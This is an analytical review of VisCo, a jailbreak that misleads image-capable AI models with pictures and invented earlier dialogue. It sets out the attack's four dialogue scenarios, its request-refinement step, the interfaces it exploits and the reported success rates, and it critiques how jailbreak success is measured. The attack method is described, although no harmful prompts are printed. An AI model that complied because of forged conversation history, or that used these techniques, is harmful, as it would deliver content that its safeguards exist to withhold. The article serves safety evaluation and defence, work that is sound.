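# VisCo: a jailbreak that misleads multimodal AI models with images and invented dialogue

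## What VisCo is and how it differs from earlier image attacks

VisCo, short for Visual Contextual Attack, is a method for getting AI models that accept images to answer requests they should refuse. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Purdue University published it in July 2025. The attacker writes both sides of a conversation about a picture, ends it with a harmful request, and sends it to the model as if the earlier exchanges had taken place. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Contextual Attack* that the method succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85% of the requests in one standard test set, compared with 22.2% for an older image attack.

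### Why image input gives attackers a second channel

VisCo targets multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take both images and text as input. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes their usual design. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and text together and writes the answer. The language model is usually an existing one that its developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests.

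A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give an answer that its safety training should have made it refuse. Gong and colleagues also have a formal version. Take a forbidden request *Q* and some transformation *J* of it. Then *J* is a jailbreak if

Pr[the answer to *J(Q)* serves *Q*] > Pr[the answer to *Q* serves *Q*].

Any increase, however small, meets that standard. A serious attack differs from a trivial one in the size of the increase, which depends heavily on how a paper counts a success.

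One explanation for why pictures make this easier is that they give an attacker many more possible inputs to choose from. A sentence can only change a word at a time, whereas an image has a great many pixels that can each change in tiny steps. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open model in which a small picture takes up as much of the input as 32 words or word fragments. Text of that length could take about 10^128 forms, and the picture about 10^362,507.

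Gong and colleagues instead attribute the problem to training. Developers had trained these models to interpret pictures, but most of the safety training used only text, so a model could understand a dangerous picture without having learned to refuse it. Three years later, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models in *MME-Safety* and still described mixed image-and-text input as an easy way around safeguards designed for one kind of input.

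### Three earlier kinds of image attack

Qi and colleagues used adversarial noise, adjusting an image's pixels step by step until a model became likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. They then placed the image in front of other harmful requests, and the model complied with many that were unrelated to those sentences. The content of the picture doesn't matter (one of theirs started as a photo of a panda), but computing the adjustments requires access to the model's internals. The images transferred to some extent among the three open models in the study, but the method is much better suited to models that an attacker can download than to commercial ones.

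FigStep, from November 2023, dropped that requirement. It is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker only has to send inputs and read outputs. It is also the best-known typographic attack. The harmful request appears as text in an image, and the accompanying typed message is innocuous. Gong and colleagues report an average success rate of 82.5% on six open-source models.

The third kind of attack pairs a request with a picture of its subject. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that the open model LLaVA-1.5 nearly always refused harmful questions accompanied by an unrelated photo. The attack succeeded on 5.1% of questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. It succeeded far more often with a relevant picture. They hypothesize that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which developers had typically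 trained without safety examples, whereas the language model determines the response when the picture is irrelevant. Based on this idea, they built a test set of 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, with three images for each question: a generated picture, the key phrase as text, and the two combined. Attacks using these images are called query-relevant (QR) attacks.

Their own results don't fit the hypothesis very well. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, plain text succeeded 41.0% of the time on average, the generated picture 45.4%, the lettering 71.5% and the combination 72.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the lettering. The picture did help in some scenarios. For illegal activity, it raised success from 5.3% to 22.7%, but the lettering raised it to 79.4%. The plain-text average is high because the set includes topics such as financial advice and legal opinion, where the model answered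 most questions without any attack.

The VisCo paper uses the combined version as its main baseline, so the older image attack that VisCo beats is partly a typographic attack.

### Attacks that invent the conversation

VisCo also descends from attacks that use no images. In many systems, the caller's software sends the model the entire conversation with every message, so whoever controls that software can also write the model's earlier replies.

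Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, showed that exploiting this takes little effort. They inserted a made-up earlier reply in which the model seemed willing to help, then tried 11 forbidden tasks on a range of commercial and open models, up to five times each, and checked the outputs by hand. Nearly every model complied with most tasks, though Llama 2, one of the oldest tested, complied with none. In the same month, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, stated more generally that the same request produces a different distribution of answers after a different history, and that most earlier attacks had left the history empty.

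The earlier attack most similar to VisCo is *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which comes from the same laboratory and has the same first author. It places an invented, mildly harmful answer in the conversation before the real request. The paper reports an average success rate of 94.8% across eight models, and 94.5% on GPT-4o. These rates are not directly comparable with VisCo's 85%, because the requests and the number of attempts allowed per request differ. But invented dialogue was already a strong attack on GPT-4o without images, which raises the question of what the images add.

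### The case for a "vision-centric" jailbreak

Miao and colleagues contrast VisCo with earlier image attacks, in which they argue the image mostly works as a trigger. An image altered with noise has no relevant meaning, lettering repeats the request in another format, and a QR picture illustrates the subject without adding to the question. The images are also often ambiguous, and they aren't set in a believable situation.

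VisCo is a vision-centric jailbreak, defined as one in which the image is "a necessary component in constructing a complete and realistic jailbreak context". This means that the scenario depends on the image. If the dialogue discusses a particular room or building, for example, it stops making sense without the picture. Whether the model would refuse without the picture is an empirical question that the definition leaves open.

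Miao and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 3 July 2025 and revised it that September. The paper, by Ziqi Miao, Yi Ding, Lijun Li and Jing Shao, appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing, in Suzhou. A third version, dated 18 November 2026, names five more authors and adds an appendix on how the team combined scores from repeated attempts, but the headline figures are unchanged. Between the conference and that version, the laboratory published another image attack, *Contextual Image Attack* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which centres on putting the harmful scenario into the picture itself.

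### How the attack is built

The input is an invented conversation between a user and the target model (the model under attack), three exchanges long by default, followed by one final request. The target receives all of this in a single submission and answers once.

In a real multi-turn attack, someone leads a model step by step towards forbidden material, and the model can refuse at any step. VisCo imitates such a conversation with invented earlier turns, so the model has only one chance to refuse, at the end of a record in which it seems to have cooperated all along.

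The first of VisCo's two stages produces the dialogue. It starts from a picture, either one that comes with the request or one generated for the purpose, and builds the exchanges around it in one of four ways:

- *Image-Grounded Scenario Simulation* is fiction: the conversation treats the picture as the setting of a story.
- *Image Multi-Perspective Analysis* looks at the same picture from contrasting viewpoints, such as safety and risk.
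- *Iterative Image Interrogation* is an argument, in which the invented user keeps questioning and challenging what the model supposedly said about the picture.
- *Exploiting Image Hallucination* relies on false claims about an ambiguous picture, which the dialogue treats as if the image supported them.

The second stage revises the final request. After several rewritings, a request can drift so far that even a full answer would no longer give the attacker what they originally wanted. This stage compares the request with the original intent, corrects any drift, and makes the wording less conspicuous, repeating the process up to three times. The two aims conflict, since a request vague enough to pass unnoticed may also get a vague and harmless answer. A test of VisCo therefore has to score each answer against the original request, because counting the times a model failed to refuse would overstate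 the danger.

### Why it might work

The first explanation is that language models continue a text consistently, so a record of cooperation makes further cooperation more likely. *Response Attack* calls this contextual priming, a term from psychology for an earlier stimulus biasing a later response. It adds that safety training mostly targets harmful requests and tends to overlook harm that builds up in the preceding conversation. Microsoft's researchers took a similar view, that systems check the user's latest message but trust the conversation history.

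Models do not always go along with invented text attributed to them, though. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted text in models' earlier output that contradicted their stable preferences on trivial questions, such as whether they favour indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the planted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never misidentified its own text as foreign. It also often returned to its own preference without mentioning the tampering, doing so in 28% of cases when the planted text was a complete earlier turn.

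This weakens the consistency explanation but does not refute it. All the models Wang and colleagues studied resisted planted text much more when it contradicted their usual answer than when it agreed with it, and much of a VisCo dialogue is ordinary talk about a picture. Their questions were also harmless by design, so the study does not show how strongly an invented history influences a model compared with its training to refuse.

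The other explanation is that the attack spreads the harmful meaning across the picture, the invented turns and the final request, so none of these need look alarming alone. A filter that reads only the last message would have little to catch. This fits with Gong and colleagues' finding that safety training does not carry over to images. But it also fits an attack in which the dialogue alone spreads the harm and the picture contributes nothing, so it is not evidence that the image matters until someone tests the parts separately.

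### What the attacker needs

VisCo does not require access to the target model's internals, but it uses several helper models to describe images, generate images and write text. The helpers in the paper are general-purpose or openly available models, and none was built for this attack.

Above all, the attacker needs an interface that accepts model turns written by the caller, which consumer chat products generally do not offer. In its blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), which accompanies Russinovich and Salem's paper, Microsoft names ChatGPT and its own Copilot as safe from invented history because their servers keep the conversation. A user of such a product could still attempt a real multi-turn attack, but that would not be VisCo, and VisCo's success rates would not apply to it.

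The systems exposed to VisCo are developer interfaces and open models that people run on their own machines. The developer interfaces have changed little as of late 2026. Anthropic lets callers write Claude's earlier messages themselves, according to *Using the Messages API*. Newer Claude models reject requests that end with a half-written reply for the model to continue, but this restriction doesn't apply to a VisCo input, which ends with a user's message. OpenAI lets developers send alternating user and model messages in one request, and its reference manual describes the model's messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". Google's *Interactions API* lets developers either keep the history on Google's servers or send it in full.

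The attack requires an interface that accepts invented turns, but the model behind it may still refuse, and providers can filter inputs and outputs. Russinovich and Salem suggest preventing forged turns by either keeping the conversation history on the server or attaching a cryptographic signature to each genuine reply so that forgeries can be detected. Both methods work only where a company controls access. Someone running a downloaded model controls its entire input, so the model itself would have to be changed to reject unsigned history.

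Miao and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation. They wrote VisCo's dialogue templates by hand for each of the four scenarios, which makes the method harder to adapt to new subjects and unexpected requests. They hope to automate that step. The published success rates describe only these four templates, so it is unclear how well they represent vision-centric jailbreaks in general.

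## The authors' own experiments

Miao and colleagues tested VisCo on three sets of harmful requests. Most of the evidence comes from the 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench. SafeBench-Tiny, from the FigStep project, has 50 requests on 10 topics. Its original images contain only text, so the team replaced them with generated pictures. The team also used 110 items from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each of these items refers to an accompanying picture.

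The paper tests VisCo on MM-SafetyBench against four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the open model InternVL2.5-78B. The tests on smaller sets also include two more open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-7B. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and the November 2026 revision adds no newer ones.

Two of the targets, unlike GPT-4o, are also connected to the attack itself. InternVL2.5-78B is the helper that describes pictures, and a close relative of Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the conversations. Models may be easier to mislead with text that they or a relative wrote, but the experiments don't test this.

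### How the paper counts a success

GPT-4o judges each answer, giving it a toxicity score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully serves the harmful request). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced the scale in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a study of text-only models. A refusal gets a 1, and an answer that engages with the request but doesn't fully serve its purpose gets a 3. Clearly prohibited content gets a 4 if it falls short of what the user wanted and a 5 if it fully meets the request.

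The researchers wanted a better test of whether an attack worked than the common shortcut of searching answers for refusal phrases. In one example, a model was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one that found no good evidence of a link. The phrase search counted this as a successful attack because the model hadn't refused, while GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, gave it a score of 1.

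VisCo counts an attack as successful only if its GPT-4o judge gives it a 5 on a five-point scale, a strict standard. *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky training data with the same judge model and a five-point scale, also counts 4s.

The number of attempts makes success easier, however. For each request, the team made up to five complete attacks, each with a new conversation and a new final request. If the judge's scores for these attempts are *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, with *m* at most 5, the paper keeps only the highest:

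*t* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ).

The reported toxicity score is the average of *t* over all requests, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which *t* = 5. A model that refuses four attacks and complies with the fifth counts the same as one that complies with all five. In an appendix added in the revision, Miao and colleagues caution that these figures are not "statistics for a randomly selected response".

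### Results on the three test sets

On MM-SafetyBench, VisCo succeeded far more often than the query-relevant (QR) attack.

| Target model | QR | QR with new pictures | VisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.20% | 23.63% | 85.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.57% | 25.00% | 86.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.07% | 33.99% | 91.07% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 34.05% | 39.52% | 89.88% |

The average toxicity score was between 4.78 and 4.88 for VisCo, depending on the model, and between 2.48 and 3.21 for QR.

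The middle column addresses an obvious objection, which is that VisCo might simply have had better images. The team made new pictures from more relevant descriptions, using a newer version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and gave them to the QR attack. Success on GPT-4o rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and the largest gain on any model was 5.5 points. Better pictures alone therefore explain little of the difference. (One number in this comparison must be wrong. The average toxicity score for illegal activity on GPT-4o is 0.86, on a scale that starts at 1. That category has only 97 requests, so the error barely affects the overall average.)

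VisCo's overall success rate on GPT-4o was 85%, but it varied widely by category. VisCo succeeded on 64.4% of hate speech requests and 99.4% of political lobbying requests, compared with 0.6% and 64.7% for QR. Lobbying is one of the milder topics in the set, along with legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decision-making, so QR's high rate there is less alarming than it looks.

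The published percentages imply that outside these five categories, VisCo succeeded on 829 of 972 requests (85.3%) and QR on 130 (13.4%). Mild requests raised the baseline's score but not VisCo's.

The success rate also depends on the type of invented conversation, ranging from 76% to 88% on GPT-4o across the four scenario types. The main results use only one type, and it isn't the most successful of the four.

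On SafeBench-Tiny, VisCo succeeded on 76% of requests (38) with GPT-4o, compared with 12% (6) for FigStep. The gap was smaller on some other models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where VisCo reached 86% and FigStep 64%. Replacing the commercial model that writes VisCo's conversations with an open one lowered success on GPT-4o from 76% to 68%, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on one particular model to write them.

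Success rates on HarmBench were similar. The four scenario types succeeded on 80% to 89% of its items with GPT-4o, and on 76% to 97% across all six models. The paper gives no results for another attack on these items, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to VisCo and how much to the requests being easy.

### What each part of the attack contributes

The team ran its ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, on SafeBench-Tiny with GPT-4o. For this experiment, it made one attempt per request instead of five.

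| Version of VisCo | Successes out of 50 | ASR | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack (three exchanges) | 25 | 50% | 3.72 |
| Without the invented dialogue | 18 | 36% | 3.34 |
| Without refinement of the final request | 21 | 42% | 3.68 |
| Two exchanges | 21 | 42% | 3.84 |
| Four exchanges | 27 | 54% | 3.98 |

Miao and colleagues take the drop from 50% to 36% as a sign that the dialogue is essential to loosening the model's restrictions. The drop is seven requests. A standard test that treats the two results as separate samples gives *p* ≈ 0.16, so if the dialogue made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

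Both versions used the same 50 requests, so a better test would compare them request by request. Given the reported totals, that test would yield a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at most one request had succeeded without the dialogue and failed with it. That could well have happened, but the paper doesn't report results for individual requests.

This ablation may also overstate what the dialogue adds, because the final requests printed in the paper refer back to the earlier discussion. Those references make no sense once the dialogue is removed, and a request written to stand alone might have done better than 36%.

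The other differences are smaller still. Refinement accounts for four requests, and a fourth exchange adds two. According to the appendix, each request is worth two percentage points, and readers should interpret the four-point gain from a longer dialogue with that in mind. The appendix also points out that, oddly, the two-exchange version has a higher toxicity score than the default but a lower success rate. This is because the shorter dialogue produced fewer complete answers but more half-compliant ones. In the published averages, answers that fell short of a 5 scored 3.0 with two exchanges and 2.4 with three. With so few requests, the difference may also be chance.

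The reworded final request succeeded on 18 requests without the dialogue, three times as many as FigStep. Raising the number of attempts from one to five increased the full attack's successes from 25 to 38. That gain of 13 is larger than the gain from any component in the ablation.

The ablation does not test whether the attack needs the image, because none of these versions removes the image and keeps the dialogue. The team mentions only the final request when describing the version without dialogue, and doesn't specify whether the image stayed. If the image was also removed, the seven-request drop is the combined effect of losing both.

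### Why five attempts do not break nearly everything

A success rate of 50% on one attempt might seem to imply almost certain success after five. If every request had an independent 50% chance each time, the share broken at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ ≈ 97%.

The actual figure was 76%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With 25 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt rate runs from about 37% to 63%, and even a 37% rate would give 90% success after five attempts.

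The likelier explanation is that success clusters. VisCo breaks some requests almost every time and others rarely or never, and repetition does little for either group. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a model of this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They give each request its own fixed chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate after *N* attempts is then

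ASR(*N*) = 1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function.

Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives 50% after one attempt and 75.4% after five, very close to VisCo's results. The curve is then U-shaped, with about a fifth of requests having less than a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt and another fifth more than 90%. Two parameters are enough to match almost any two results, so the close fit doesn't confirm the model. Miao and colleagues warn that their totals don't show the success rate of a single attempt on the main tests, or how success would grow with more attempts.

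But other attacks show the same pattern. In text-only experiments with 100 attempts per request, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that attacks succeeded nearly every time on one group of requests and rarely on a long tail of others. On many requests they never succeeded, so the researchers had to add a separate group with a success rate of exactly zero to the beta model.

The danger depends on the request, because the successes behind the 76% rate are clustered rather than random. An attacker may need only one attempt with a vulnerable request but may gain little from retrying a resistant one.

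### Whether the comparison with older attacks is fair

The paper specifies up to five attempts per request for VisCo but gives no number for QR or FigStep. An attack that gets more attempts will look stronger even if each attempt is no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it drew 392 answers per request for its own method and only one for the rival.

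They also sent 160 plain requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. They recommend that anyone reporting the best of several attempts compare the result with simply repeating the plain request.

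VisCo's lead is too large for this to explain all of it. Suppose QR had only one attempt. For a given average success rate, extra attempts help most when every request is equally easy to break. Five attempts at an average of 22.2% could then reach at most

1 − (1 − 0.222)⁵ ≈ 71.5%,

still well short of 85%. The same calculation leaves VisCo ahead on the other three models, though by only about 2 points on InternVL2.5-78B. These are generous limits for QR, since clustering would keep the real figures lower. Simply resending the same QR input would also achieve little here, because the team set the target models to answer with minimal randomness. A fair test would give QR five different pictures or phrasings for each request.

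SafeBench-Tiny allows a more direct comparison. On GPT-4o, a single VisCo attempt succeeded on 50% of requests, while FigStep succeeded on 12% with however many attempts it had. This 38-point gap is far too large to be chance, and it is a better estimate of VisCo's advantage over FigStep than the published 64 points.

### How far to trust the judge

All these figures depend on GPT-4o's scores. Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors by a judge affect a success rate when each request gets one attempt. If the true rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is

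TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen when a judge compares two attacks on one model, if one attack produces answers that are harder to score.

Allowing several attempts per request makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly gave a score of 5 to 2% of harmless answers, a request that never succeeded would still have a 9.6% chance of being counted as a success after five attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice, using 6,642 answers labelled by people. An attack that relied on heavy repetition had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false alarms. The four judges in that study, which did not include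 GPT-4o, often did little better than chance, but people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals.

Judges can also miss real harm, which would make an attack look weaker than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three small language models with human labels on 596 answers and found that the models recognised only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge raised few false alarms but agreed with people less often than Llama Guard, a specialised safety classifier, did. VisCo's true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

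GPT-4o also judges its own answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models can favour their own output. Self-judging is unlikely to be the main reason for VisCo's high scores, because success rates under the same judge were even higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B. It could still distort comparisons between target models. It is harder to tell how much practical help a score of 5 represents. One GPT-4o answer with that score gives ideas for a crime novel, but the paper prints little more than its headings, so readers can't tell how useful the full version would have been to a criminal.

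The team did not test VisCo against any defence, such as a filter that checks answers before the user sees them, so the success rates don't show how often VisCo would work against a defended system.

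## Repeat tests by later papers

Two later papers tested VisCo as a baseline for their own attacks. *Contextual Image Attack* (December 2025) comes from the laboratory that developed VisCo. Only *Dressed in Authority* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test, and its VisCo figures appear to measure something different from the original 85%.

### The laboratory's own rerun

The Contextual Image Attack (CIA) paper compares its method, which uses a single picture and no invented dialogue, with VisCo on a subset of 168 MM-SafetyBench requests. The CIA team sent the target models the attack inputs that the VisCo team had released, with up to five attempts per request. The test repeats the answering and scoring, with the same judge model and threshold of 5, but it doesn't show whether another team could build inputs that work as well.

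| Target model | VisCo | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.71% | 86.31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.71% | 86.90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.10% | 91.07% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.86% | 85.12% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 92.86% | 82.14% |

*Contextual Image Attack* describes its method, CIA, as significantly better than prior work. That is true compared with the QR attack, which had a 20.24% success rate on GPT-4o, but not compared with VisCo, which succeeded on 144 requests on that model while CIA succeeded on 145. The main text gives results for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where CIA leads, and an appendix covers the other three models. VisCo leads on two of those three, by 13 and 18 requests. Across all five models, VisCo succeeded 748 times out of 840 and CIA 725 times.

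CIA averages 90.8% over the five models on SafeBench-Tiny, compared with 83.2% for VisCo. However, according to the appendix, the team reused VisCo's published figures. The comparison also uses the most successful of CIA's four picture styles but not the most successful of VisCo's four dialogue types. That type, which makes false claims about an ambiguous picture, reached 84% to 96% on these models and averaged 91.2%, according to Miao and colleagues.

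The CIA paper also argues that VisCo costs much more to run, because it needs several rounds of dialogue, several images and powerful helper models, while CIA needs one picture per request. This is plausible, but the paper gives no cost figures. CIA also revises each picture up to six times and counts a success if any of five versions works, which adds to its own cost.

The rerun is more useful for judging whether five attempts gave VisCo an unfair lead. SI-Attack, an older image attack, also had up to five attempts per request but succeeded on only 23.8% of requests with GPT-4o, so extra attempts evidently aren't enough to make a weak attack succeed often on this model.

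### How far a plain request gets

*Contextual Image Attack* also includes a baseline missing from the VisCo paper, in which the harmful requests are sent as plain text. On SafeBench-Tiny, GPT-4o fully complied with 5 of the 50 plain-text requests (10%). FigStep, the older attack that VisCo beats, succeeded on 6 (12%), so it was hardly better than plain text on GPT-4o. But on Gemini 2.0 Flash, FigStep succeeded on 54% and plain text on 2%.

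VisCo's ablation used the same 50 requests, so the plain-text result can serve as its baseline. A single VisCo attempt succeeded on 50% of the requests with the invented dialogue and 36% without it. Relative to the 10% baseline, the reworded final request (possibly with its picture) adds 26 percentage points and the dialogue adds another 14.

Those two numbers are rough because they compare results across papers. The experiments took place months apart, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in between. It is also unclear how many attempts each plain request had. If it was more than one, the plain-text rate is too high and the real gain from rewording is larger. The gap between 5 and 18 successes is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.002, treating the results as separate samples). It is reasonable to conclude that the final request substantially raises the success rate even without the dialogue,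 but exactly how much each contributes is much less certain.

Repeating a plain request would probably not close the gap on GPT-4o. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested plain harmful requests on six models and found an average success rate of 13.58% on one attempt and 30.00% at the maximum number of queries. Most of that rise came from older models such as Vicuna, where the rate rose from 32.4% to 83.0%. On GPT-4o, it rose from 4.6% to 7.0%.

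### An independent test on GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues tested VisCo on GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, using the same MM-SafetyBench subset. The table shows their results beside the GPT-4o rerun from *Contextual Image Attack*. The category sizes, calculated from the published percentages, add up to 168, and each is roughly a tenth of the category's size in the full benchmark.

| Category | Requests | Plain text, GPT-4.1 | VisCo, GPT-4.1 | VisCo, GPT-4o |
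|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 10 | 0% | 55.3% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech | 16 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Malware | 5 | 40.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 14 | 14.3% | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Economic harm | 12 | 0% | 46.3% | 75.0% |
| Fraud | 15 | 0% | 77.6% | 93.3% |
| Sexually explicit content | 11 | 9.1% | 33.7% | 72.7% |
| Privacy violation | 14 | 7.1% | 82.2% | 100% |
| These eight together | 97 | 8.2% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
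| Political lobbying | 15 | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Legal opinion | 13 | 100% | 100% | 84.6% |
| Financial advice | 17 | 100% | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| Health consultation | 11 | 100% | 100% | 81.8% |
| Government decisions | 15 | 100% | 98.7% | 80.0% |
| These five together | 71 | 100% | 98.7% | 87.3% |

In the last five categories, the judge counted GPT-4.1's answer to every plain-text request as a success. VisCo's near-perfect scores there therefore don show that it can bypass refusals, and on political lobbying it scored slightly lower than plain text. Averaged over all 168 requests, plain text would have a success rate of 47%, so a single total for this benchmark can be misleading.

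In the other eight categories, which are harder, VisCo succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with 8% for plain text. In the laboratory's rerun, VisCo scored 84.5% without the easy categories, so they don't explain its high score there, just as they don't in the original experiment.

It is harder to say why the rate is 65% here and about 85% in the other two. Liu and colleagues label the row "VisCo-Avg" and never define it. Every other attack's score corresponds to a whole number of requests, as it should if each request either succeeds or fails. VisCo's scores don't (55.3% of 10 requests is 5.53), so they can't be simple best-of-five counts. Averaging such counts over the four dialogue types wouldn't produce these scores either. That would give four results per request, and a score of 99.4% on 17 requests needs at least ten, if each request has the same number.

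The row most likely gives the average success rate of individual attempts. That alone could explain the lower rate, given how much VisCo gained from extra attempts in the original experiments. So the 65% rate is not evidence that GPT-4.1 resists VisCo better than GPT-4o does.

The group's own attack, which presents requests in official-looking documents, succeeded on 72 of the 97 requests in these eight categories (74%), 9 percentage points ahead of VisCo overall. VisCo did better on hate speech, with 64.9% against the newer attack's 50%. If the VisCo figures are averages over attempts, this comparison is fairer than one using VisCo's best of five attempts would be.

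### Why success rates from different papers don't line up

The experiments also judge success differently. The VisCo and CIA experiments count only a score of 5 out of 5 as a success, while Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o decide, yes or no, whether an answer achieves the harmful intent.

The QR attack shows how much this can matter, because both later papers ran it on the same subset. It succeeded on none of the 11 health consultation requests in *Contextual Image Attack* and on all 11 in *Dressed in Authority*. Across the five mild categories, it succeeded on 23 of 71 requests in the first paper and 66 in the second. The papers targeted different models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), but QR's success rates on the two were almost equal in another of the Liu group's tests, at 16.1% and 17.1%. The scoring rule is therefore the more likely cause of the gap, although the Liu group's test had no mild categories.

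In the eight harder categories, QR also had 22 successes under the yes-or-no rule, compared with 11 under the original standard. This suggests that the yes-or-no rule is more lenient, so VisCo's 65% might have been even lower under the original standard.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of scoring method affects results. They ran eight text attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. Attacks that use less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. In one set of 50 answers that the researchers read, 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

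Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse which attack ranks higher. In a test on Vicuna, one attack led another by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five answers per request, the first attack trailed by 16% to 66%. They caution that the change also gave one of the attacks fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

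Changing the judge model may matter less if the scoring rule stays the same. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) rescored one set of GPT-4o answers with a different company's model, and the success rate fell only from 82.02% to 81.13%. But that paper counts a score of 4 or more as a success, which is a looser rule than VisCo's, so its 82% is not directly comparable to VisCo's 85% on the same benchmark and target model. Under VisCo's rule, the newer attack's success rate could only be the same or lower.

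Results from different test sets would not be comparable even with the same judge and number of attempts. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark for image attacks, found that requests phrased as instructions succeeded more often than those phrased as statements or requests for advice. Success also varied strongly with the type of risk.

Liu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human experts on 100 answers to their own attack. The experts counted 69 successes and GPT-4o counted 65. This is reassuring about the overall success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers. The check included no VisCo answers, which may be easier or harder to score.

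### Ambiguous pictures in the benchmark

The Liu group also criticises the pictures in MM-SafetyBench. Following the VisCo team's procedure, they regenerated the images with a stronger image generator, then asked GPT-4.1 whether each expressed the intended harmful meaning. GPT-4.1 still classed 70.2% as ambiguous. In one example, chatbots interpreted a picture meant to show someone hacking into a database as being about archiving documents.

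This weakens the control in which Miao and colleagues regenerated the QR attack's pictures and found a gain of only 1.4 points on GPT-4o. If most of the new pictures were still unclear, the control shows that this particular regeneration made little difference, but not how well QR would do with pictures that clearly show their subject.

Ambiguity is less of a problem for VisCo, because the dialogue can give an ordinary room or building a role in the scenario. But then most of the harmful meaning comes from the text, which weakens the claim that the image is necessary. The 70.2% figure depends on how one model interpreted the pictures, and the Liu group used it to argue for a new dataset built from real photographs, so it is better treated as a warning than as a precise measurement.

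### Newer models

Neither later paper tested VisCo on a model newer than GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, but only with unmodified requests, QR and their own attack. Their own attack succeeded on 60% to 64% of requests and QR on 8% to 24%.

The closest thing to a repeat test is another group's test of CIA. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites VisCo without testing it, but tests CIA on eight more recent models. The test used seven of the eight harder MM-SafetyBench categories, leaving out sexually explicit content. CIA succeeded on 65.1% of requests on average, with rates of 62.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, 53.4% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the laboratory's own test on GPT-4o, CIA succeeded on 78 of 86 requests (91%) in the same seven categories.

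Stricter scoring is unlikely to explain that drop. Wu and colleagues accept an answer that scores at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and at least 3 out of 5 for both detail and relevance, which is easier to meet than a perfect 5. But they don't say how many of CIA's pictures they tried per request, and a single try would lower the rate even if the newer models were no safer. VisCo's success rate on these models could be quite different, since CIA sends no invented dialogue.

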